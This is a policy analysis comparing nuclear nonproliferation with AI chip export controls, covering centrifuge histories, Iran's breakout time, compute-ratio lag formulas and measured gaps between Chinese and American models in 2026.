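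In practice, leading developers have also raised their spending. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Leading developers also increasingly keep new methods secret, and they may gain more from each method than smaller developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements work better at larger scale. In its experiments, switching from an older design to the now standard Transformer cut the compute needed about 6-fold in small training runs, but 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. The smallest developers may therefore benefit less from the access effect than the table suggests.

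A group that cannot afford to train a model can still run one that it has stolen or that somebody else has released. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can reliably recall them.

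### Which dangers call for which aim

Preventing acquisition makes sense for capabilities that stay dangerous however good everyone else's models become. These would include help with biological weapons, if the fears about it are right, and the ability to attack infrastructure that its owners cannot patch. In either case, the dangerous group may be very small and live anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues direct their nonproliferation proposals at terrorists and small pariah states. For rivals such as China, they propose deterrence, in which each side could sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. A control that only keeps China a year behind would do little against a terrorist group using a model from America or another country.

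Few capabilities can justify the effort needed to prevent their acquisition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs a scarce physical material. A similar effort applied to AI in general would also block many harmless uses.

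Preserving a lead makes more sense when the danger is losing a contest, since the outcome depends on relative strength. Economic competition, most military uses and the defence of regularly updated software are all contests in this sense. A small advantage can be enough, as in financial trading, where the slightly faster firm takes most of the profit. Automated AI research is also a contest if the fear is that a rival will get it first, although a lead would then matter most when AI research began to accelerate.

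If the fear is instead that people will lose control of such a system, a lead does not protect against it, because the leader is likely to build the system first and export controls do not restrain the exporter. Barnett therefore proposes that governments keep the ability to prohibit training above a compute threshold everywhere, including in their own countries, with inspections to reassure rivals.

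If a capability must not spread, a lead only delays the danger. A rival gains the capability later, and smaller groups follow as costs fall. The leader's newer models help only if they can defend against the older ones. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" and favors using it to prepare for wide access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread, because restricting it becomes less feasible as developers multiply. For instance, suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would obstruct attackers whatever model they used.

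Barnett is less willing to rely on adaptation. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to control even small groups of chips that could run it, and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to prevent anyone from training such a model. The better approach depends on how long the defences take to put in place. A supplier can start screening DNA orders before the dangerous model arrives. But open models that run on consumer hardware have trailed the frontier by a year or less, and replacing software that a power grid has run for decades may take longer than that.

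## How is success judged when the aim is that no new state gets the bomb?

If the aim is to keep states below a fixed threshold, the obvious measure of success is how many have crossed it. By that measure, nonproliferation has gone far better than American officials expected in the early 1960s. But a count of nuclear-armed states does not show how close the others are or why some stopped, so analysts also look at abandoned programmes, years of delay and breakout time. These measures can give different results. In December 2026, for example, Iran had no known bomb, but international inspectors did not know where its most highly enriched uranium was.

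### The forecast of 1963

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study from his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which Robichaud describes in Asterisk. The study listed eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Many more were expected to follow because the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five.

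| State named in 1963 | What happened | Bomb by 1973? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Tested in 1964 | Yes |
| Israel | Built a bomb secretly in 1967 | Yes |
| India | Exploded a device in 1974 | No, a year late |
| South Africa | Built six warheads, then gave them up in 1989 | No |
| Sweden | Ran a fairly advanced programme, then stopped | No |
| Australia | Explored the option, then stopped | No |
| Japan | Did early research only | No |
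| West Germany | Explored the option, then stopped | No |

Two of the eight had a bomb by the deadline and two more got one later. Three of those four have one today. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, are also among the nine states that now have the bomb.

Since McNamara's study listed states that *might* get the bomb, two out of eight is not a bad result. The larger error was to expect many others to follow soon afterwards. Most forecasters of the time made the same mistake because they worked out which states could build a bomb and assumed that they would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it was physically able. The CIA reasoned similarly after India's 1974 test, when it listed ten more states with the potential and the incentive. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have got the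 bomb since.

Even a simple count of states with the bomb needs rules about which to include. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance. Carlson (2022) considers South Africa the only nuclear-armed state to have disarmed, presumably because the other three had inherited their weapons rather than made them. A count also misses secret programmes. Iraq worked on a bomb while it was a member of the NPT, and inspectors overlooked the programme for years because it had no obvious links to the sites Iraq had declared.

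### Programmes that stopped short

A second measure is the share of states seeking a bomb that got one. Scott Kemp, in *Research Activities*, a set of slides on his work as a nuclear scientist at MIT, lists 32 countries with some history of nuclear ambition. Nine have weapons and South Africa once had them. Another 14 sought weapons without success, three wanted them, and five sought only the option of building them. Of the 24 that sought or obtained weapons, 10 (42 percent) succeeded.

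That percentage depends on how far a state must go before it counts as having tried. Kemp's 14 unsuccessful seekers include Sweden, Switzerland and Australia. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), places all three in only an "exploration" phase. Without them, the success rate would be 48 percent. Montgomery also warns that states in the same category differ a lot, with Sweden getting much further than Japan.

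Members of the NPT have a better record. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted nine states known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear technology after joining. He judged that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. That judgment is too generous to the treaty, because North Korea secretly separated plutonium while a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

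It is harder to say why the others stopped. The Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot be the reason the 1963 forecast was wrong, because it first met in 1975, two years after the forecast's deadline. Exporters did withhold some technology before then, and the United States classified its centrifuge research in 1960. But the United States was also spreading civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme, and a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued a bomb in those years. Japan and West Germany had advanced industries and could probably have built one, but they might have lost American protection by doing so.

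Proliferation slowed after 1974. Seven countries had built or tested a nuclear device by the end of that year, and only three more have done so in the half-century since. But suppliers tightened their rules at about the same time as other pressures grew. The United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that gave up the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. NPT membership rose from 46 to 91 countries by 1975. Later, the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered more than any of these. Some states may also have had no enemy threatening enough to justify building a bomb.

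States that never wanted a bomb make every one of these policies look more successful. A more useful way to judge export controls in particular is to ask whether the states that tried to make fissile material needed imports to do it.

### Kemp's study of centrifuges

Export controls may slow a programme even if they cannot stop it. The delay is the time between the date a state would have got the bomb without the controls and the date it actually does. Nobody can observe the first date, so analysts estimate it from similar programmes elsewhere.

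Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes such a comparison for gas centrifuges. He studied their development in twenty countries, using previously secret American and British government assessments. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, the research covered 21 programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

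Nextgov's *Expert* reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", and Kemp thought that many or most of today's developing countries could match those resources. Jenkins reports that 13 of the twenty managed without outside help. Australia, for example, began in the 1960s with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had no more than six researchers in the first three years. The basic design was no longer secret by then, because the engineer Gernot Zippe had described it in a 1960 report for the University of Virginia. The director of Iraq's programme later obtained a copy.

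The simplest centrifuges are "subcritical", meaning that their rotors are short and spin below the speeds at which they would vibrate dangerously. According to Kemp's figures, countries that developed this type themselves took two years on average.

Enrichment plants had also become much smaller. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which relied on an older method, covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million, according to Kemp's study, as quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). A plant that small is very difficult to detect.

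Kemp concluded that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, the small number of nuclear states today must reflect what states want more than what they can buy. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that they seemed satisfied with having the capability in case they needed it. He wanted governments to do more to reduce the threats that make states want nuclear weapons, and to have leaders who seek them seen as villains rather than heroes.

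He did not propose abolishing export controls. In his view, they still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or to take other routes to a bomb, such as plutonium. They can also further hinder a state that manages research badly, as Libya did and Iraq may have done.

The study gives better evidence of what industrial countries could do than of what almost any state could do. Australia, Italy and Sweden had engineers and precision manufacturers that many states lack. A state with a working centrifuge must also build a whole plant of them, run it for months and then turn the uranium into a weapon. Still, the history shows that export controls cannot be relied on to stop a reasonably competent state that is willing to settle for simple machines.

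### The customers of A.Q. Khan

Montgomery disputes that the spread of technology makes the spread of weapons much easier. His example is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the 1970s. Through Khan, the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp describe in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Montgomery argues that the technology Khan supplied slowed most of these countries' programmes, although Khan is usually blamed for speeding them up.

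Pakistan had planned a simple subcritical centrifuge with a single rotor. It switched to a design Khan had stolen, which joined several rotor tubes with flexible bellows and had to spin safely through the speeds at which it vibrated. This type of machine enriches more uranium but is much harder to build. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work. A drawing gives the thickness of a part, but not why the designers chose it or how much it can vary before the machine fails.

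Pakistan got the bomb, but it took six years to complete its centrifuge from stolen plans, compared with an average of two years for simpler home-grown designs. The four-year difference is only a rough measure of how much the stolen plans delayed Pakistan, because its weak industry might also have slowed a simpler project.

Libya and Iran received the same design, along with used and broken parts. Khan said that both countries lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what he sold them. Iran's engineers realised that the original centrifuge was poor, but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Libya never came close to building a weapon. It may never have tried very hard, since Montgomery notes that its leaders may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

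The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts and intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000, American and British agencies knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted them. Knowledge of the design later helped sabotage Iran's centrifuges, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. North Korea did better than the others, because it chose a superior Pakistani model and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

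Exposure helps only if governments act on what they learn, which they do not always do. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection he edited, Henry Sokolski complains that the United States sat on intelligence about Khan and responded very late to North Korea's enrichment work. Montgomery acknowledges that governments let Khan's network run until it seemed dangerous.

Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Montgomery takes his six-year and two-year figures from Kemp, and both think that some states fail because they are badly organised. Montgomery's evidence covers states that bought their technology, while Kemp worries most about states that do not need to buy it. A government that had studied the Khan affair might decide to build a simple centrifuge itself, which would save it years and avoid the suppliers who exposed Libya. Tighter export controls could also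 push it to build its own. Montgomery himself asks whether exports might sometimes serve the supplier better, by discouraging buyers from developing their own technology and making them easier to monitor.

### Breakout time and Iran

Breakout time measures how close a state is to the threshold before it crosses. Analysts estimate it by dividing the enrichment work still needed for one bomb by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year. The table assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year and a bomb that needs 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent. The first two rows use Holdren's figures. The third applies the same method starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, and assumes the plant discards leftover material that is still enriched to 20 percent.

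| Starting material | Work still needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,050 SWU | 12 months |
| 5 percent reactor fuel | 1,450 SWU | 3½ months |
| 60 percent uranium | About 70 SWU | 5 days |

A state can shorten its breakout time by adding centrifuges or by stockpiling partly enriched uranium. Either step brings it closer to a bomb without changing the number of nuclear states. The breakout calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the plant and make the weapon, and it covers only the plants and stocks the analyst knows about.

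Negotiators used this measure for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran about a year from having enough material for a bomb. A year before the deal, Jenkins had drawn a different lesson from Kemp's study. He asked whether it was essential to make Iran run fewer centrifuges if controls on technology were only ever a hurdle. He suggested that convincing evidence that Iran had no interest in a bomb, together with continued inspections, might be enough. But a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build a centrifuge plant, and inspectors can't detect that change by counting centrifuges.

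The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. If Iran had no others, it lost the means to enrich the stockpile further, and its breakout time became much longer.

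But the strikes also ended the inspections that would have shown how much longer. Iran has not let the IAEA return to the bombed sites. In September 2026, the agency reported that it could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared the site, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

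In the quarter before its November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that its Supreme Leader had not authorised talks. He also said that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites themselves, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster PressTV. Eslami has a reason to make the strikes look ineffective, but Kemp's research suggests that he could be right about the centrifuges.

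Whether Iran counts as a success depends on the measure. It does if success means that the state has no known bomb, or that it was delayed for years, since Iran was buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in the 1980s and still had no known weapon some four decades later. It does not if success means that the state abandoned its programme. Nobody outside Iran can reliably calculate its breakout time, so that measure gives no clear answer. Export controls explain only part of the delay. Sabotage, sanctions, the 2015 deal and the bombing also contributed, as did Iran's own choices. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have built a bomb if it had been more patient and had not started work on a weapon too early.

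### Failure has a date

A nuclear test by a new state proves that prevention has failed, as North Korea's first test did on 9 October 2006. A state can also build a bomb without an announced test, as Israel and South Africa did, and outsiders may then learn of it only years later.

No event marks success in the same way. Sweden stopped pursuing the bomb more than half a century ago, but it could leave the NPT and start again. South Africa comes closest to a success with a date, because it gave up its warheads and joined the NPT in 1991, but the controls had already failed to prevent it from building them.

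## How is success judged when the aim is to stay ahead?

A country that wants to stay ahead has to measure its lead. Analysts measure America's lead over China in months, in chips and in how much each country uses AI, and the result can depend on which measure they choose. The same advantage in chips amounts to a shorter lead in months when AI improves faster. Even an accurate measurement would not show what export controls had achieved, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them.

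### Six measures of a lead

The most direct measure is the lag between models. Epoch AI calculates it from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model was last at that level. For example, GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months. That was the longest gap between 2023 and late 2025, and the average over that period was seven months. The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops suddenly, so the result depends heavily on the date an analyst chooses.

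The lag covers only models that outsiders can test, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that China's Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up on benchmarks 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, but doubted that it really had. The same gap in scores can also mean a longer or shorter gap in time, depending on how fast scores are rising. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent, which could mean a few weeks or many months. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose 6 points a year for older models and 14 points a year after "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. A seven-point gap would be 14 months at the older pace and six at the newer one.

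The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the rival's. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the ratio at about three for the end of 2025 by counting chips, whereas RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at roughly ten by comparing computing capacity. Neither figure measures how much compute a single developer can use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the US share of the world's advanced AI chips at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five. But if China put two-thirds of its share into one national project and the leading American project had 15 to 20 percent of the world total, the ratio between the two projects would be only 1.5 to 2.

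According to RAND, even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still train a good one by giving it priority. That leaves less compute for experiments, other developers and serving users. The lag between two countries' best models may therefore be small even when one country has far more compute.

One way to measure a lead is by chip quality, meaning the speed of individual chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that recent policy changes could shrink the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. RAND estimates that 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips might do the work of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, though they would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

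Chip output combines the speed of a country's chips with the number it makes in a year. In CFR's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. This measure leaves out imports, rented chips and existing stocks. RAND reports that TSMC made some 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. Those dies gave China the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s, but they don't count toward China's output because Chinese factories didn't make them.

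RAND prefers to measure how many AI agents, or "virtual employees", a country can run. This is the compute available for running models divided by the compute each agent needs. With ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many agents if American and Chinese agents needed the same amount each. If Chinese agents needed half as much as American ones, the United States could run only five times as many. The count also doesn't measure how good the agents are.

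The last measure is how quickly companies and armed forces adopt AI. Suppose China's models are six months behind, but American firms take 18 months to adopt a new capability and Chinese firms take nine. Chinese firms would then be using it three months before American firms. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, thought that differences in adoption could easily outweigh a lag of three to six months. McGuire replied that they could not make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also acknowledges that faster adoption could overcome a deficit in models, but predicts that armed forces will field some new capabilities within weeks. Adoption is probably the hardest of the six to measure, since a company can buy AI without changing how it works.

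Export controls act directly on chips, but most of the dangers and benefits come from what people do with models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications. A government could stay ahead in compute and still fall behind in applications.

### How a compute ratio becomes a lag

The earlier formula for the lag between a richer and a poorer lab also applies to countries, with the ratio of effective compute replacing the ratio of budgets. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, the same chips give it three times the effective compute.

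Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that the leader has *R* times as much as the rival, and that both sides' effective compute grows *g*-fold a year. To reach the leader's present level, the rival must multiply its own effective compute by *R*. In *L* years it multiplies it by *g^L*. It therefore arrives when *g^L = R*, which gives

*L = ln R / ln g*

The table applies the formula to a ratio of ten. All the numbers are illustrative.

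| Yearly growth on both sides | Lag at a ratio of 10 | Effective compute gained in one month | Ratio needed for a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20 months | 12 percent | 16 |
| 12-fold | 11 months | 23 percent | 144 |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 39 percent | 2,500 |

The 50-fold row multiplies Epoch AI's tenfold yearly gain from software by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. The resulting lag matches the average that Epoch AI measured, but this may be a coincidence. The uncertainty in the software figure alone allows a lag of anywhere from five to 12 months, and the true ratio between the leading projects is also uncertain.

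If the rival grows more slowly, the lag lengthens. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the rival's 8-fold, the ratio between them rises from 10 to 15 after one year and to about 34 after three. The rival needs a full year to make the progress that the leader made in ten months, so it falls two months further behind each year. An 11-month lag becomes 13 months after one year and 17 after three.

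Faster progress shortens the lag even if the controls work as well as before. In the table, moving from 4-fold to 12-fold growth cuts the lag from 20 months to 11, although the leader still has ten times the effective compute. Each month of lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. On scaling01's figures, the length of software task that a model can complete doubles about every four months, so a model eight months behind could handle tasks only a quarter as long. If the length doubled every eight months, the same lag would mean tasks half as long.

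Each added month of lag also requires a larger increase in the compute ratio than the last, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the lag means squaring the ratio. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. At 12-fold annual growth, that would take a ratio between 12 and 144. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times China's compute, just short of the ratio needed for a 12-month lead. A longer lead would have to come from something else, such as better American algorithms.

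The rival still crosses every fixed threshold, even if the lag is widening. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the rival's grows 8-fold, the leader reaches 1,000 times its present level in under three years, and the rival reaches that same level about 20 months later.

### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. Epoch AI calls a similar assumption in earlier research "clearly false". *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers can differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. A rival with a tenth of the chips but methods ten times as efficient would have no lag. But the study also finds that compute drives most progress at the frontier, while better methods matter more for smaller, cheaper models.

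A shortage of chips might also slow a rival's progress on algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the search for better methods as depending on compute for experiments. If that is right, a country with fewer chips would improve its methods more slowly and the lag would widen, as in the 12-fold and 8-fold example. Anthropic expects the lag to widen this way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It catalogues past innovations, checks how many developers could have made under various limits on compute, and judges that America's rivals probably already have enough hardware. Methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, so the AI Futures Project doubts that either country can keep a large advantage in algorithms.

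The formula also leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the training compute. If distillation cut a rival's training compute needs by two-thirds, a ratio of ten would have the same effect as a ratio of 3.3, and the lag would shrink from 11 months to six. Distillation could not eliminate the lag, because the rival must wait for the stronger model to exist. McGuire points out that distillation helps with only parts of training and not with running the finished model, so the ratio would still limit how many agents a country could use.

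Followers may also catch up quickly through better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in seven to ten months without buying more chips.

### The leader's own pace

Unlike the number of nuclear states, a lead depends partly on the leader's own progress. Klumpp and Hensing argue that Biden's technology policy should be judged mainly by whether it widened the US lead, so they assess subsidies for American factories as well as export controls.

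Suppose the leader's growth drops from 12-fold to 6-fold a year, perhaps because it runs short of electricity, while the rival continues at 8-fold. The ratio starts falling at once, from 10 to 7.5 after a year. But a lag calculated by Epoch AI's method would keep rising for about 13 months before it began to shrink, because the rival would still be reaching levels that the leader had passed while growing at its old rate. A government that tracked only the lag would notice the problem more than a year late.

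Export controls can also change how fast the leader advances. Lost sales leave American chipmakers with less money for research. But McGuire says every American AI company is short of compute. If factories cannot make more chips, selling one to China lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute in two ways, because it adds to China's compute and takes a chip from an American developer.

### The lag without controls

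To judge the effect of the controls alone, an analyst has to subtract the lag that would exist without them from the actual lag. Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale" because the lag shrank while they were in force, but it does not make this subtraction. If the lag fell from 14 months to seven, the controls added four months if it would otherwise have fallen to three, and nothing if it would have fallen to seven anyway.

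Core Interests' *You Can't Measure a Negative* objects that chip controls succeed by preventing Chinese capability from appearing, which officials can estimate but never observe. Kemp's comparison of centrifuge programmes showed the same problem with measuring nuclear delay. A nuclear test at least shows that prevention has failed, but observing that China lags doesn't show whether the lead is as large as it could be.

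Estimates can still narrow the range. The AI Futures Project tentatively puts the price of compute for Chinese companies about 60 percent above what it would be without controls. With the same budgets, they would have 1.6 times as much compute if there were no controls. By the formula, the controls would account for a little over two months of lag at 12-fold growth, or four months at 4-fold.

McGuire would consider that far too low, because he expects that without controls China would "scale massively" with state subsidies. If the controls had cut China's compute to a fifth of what it would have been, they would account for about eight months of the lag at 12-fold growth. The disagreement is mostly about whether Chinese companies had the money to buy more chips. The AI Futures Project cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. The controls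 caused much of the lag if Chinese companies spent less because they could not buy the chips they wanted, but less of it if they had less to spend. Anthropic, though it strongly supports the controls, writes that Chinese developers lack revenue and capital as well as chips.

### What a testable policy would state

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described it as unresolved what American controls should ultimately achieve and how to judge their success. CSIS warns that without agreed measures of success, analysts count whatever is easy to count and alternate between praising and condemning the controls.

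In January 2024, Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) asked the Government Accountability Office, the government's auditor, to assess how effective the chip controls were. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), published that December, covers how the Commerce Department wrote the rules and handled compliance problems. The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require officials to report each control's original purpose, its effects on China and on American companies, and whether it still works. A House committee passed the bill unanimously, according to Rep. Stanton's office. The reports would be useful, but officials would be describing each control's goal after seeing its results.

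Other proposals set a standard in advance. The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have the Commerce Department set a new standard each year for chip sales to certain countries. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests holding a fixed, favourable compute ratio instead of seeking the largest possible one. A ratio is easier to test than "staying ahead", and export controls affect it more directly than they affect the lag. But a government could hold the ratio and still lose its lead in models through distillation.

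A testable policy would therefore also need a target for the outcome. Before a control took effect, the government would have to name its measure, target and date, and publish its forecasts with and without the control. It would also have to state how fast it expected AI to improve, what Chinese companies would spend without the control, what the control would cost American developers, and which results would lead it to change the policy.

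For instance, BIS might forecast that in December 2028 the leading American project would have 12 times the effective compute of its Chinese rival with the control and five times without it. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, those ratios mean lags of 12 months and about eight months. Suppose the lag turned out to be nine months. If the reason was that effective compute had grown 27-fold a year on both sides, BIS would have misjudged the pace of AI, but the control could still have delivered the forecast ratio. If growth had been 12-fold as expected but the ratio had fallen to six or seven, the control would have achieved much less than BIS had forecast.

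## Have chip controls kept China behind the United States?

China trails the United States by much more in chips than in models. In most tests in 2026, its best models matched American models that were four to eight months older, while Huawei's newest AI chip was weaker than one Nvidia introduced in 2022. The controls have probably worsened China's shortage of compute, though any estimate of how much depends on inferring what would have happened without them. The shortage has not produced a long American lead in models, partly because Chinese developers train efficiently, learn from American models, and use American chips that they rent, stockpile or smuggle.

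### The lag between models

Epoch AI's seven-month average covers 2023 to 2025, when the lag ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, the most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

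CAISI scores models like students taking an exam, giving each model a capability *θ* and each benchmark task a difficulty *δ*. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability *σ(θ − δ)*, where *σ* converts any number into a probability, and finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

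DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, but the company chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any scores, and it keeps some of them private. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on contest mathematics but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. BIS, which is in the same department as CAISI, might like to see China behind, but developers cannot train a model to do well on tasks they have never seen.

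The lag was shorter by June, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own hacking tests and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

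Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, caught up with American models on some tasks but not others. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a ranking for writing web pages, but solved only 39 percent of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models solved nearly 90 percent. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at hacking.

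Two independent writers who looked at K3 as a whole still saw a lag. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, estimated three to five months. A LessWrong post, *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, said at least four months and guessed six. These are judgments rather than measurements. The most recent measurement is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which applied Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August.

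| Chinese model | Released | What the tests covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Overall capability | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Overall capability | 6 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months (CAISI); 4–7 months (UK AISI) |
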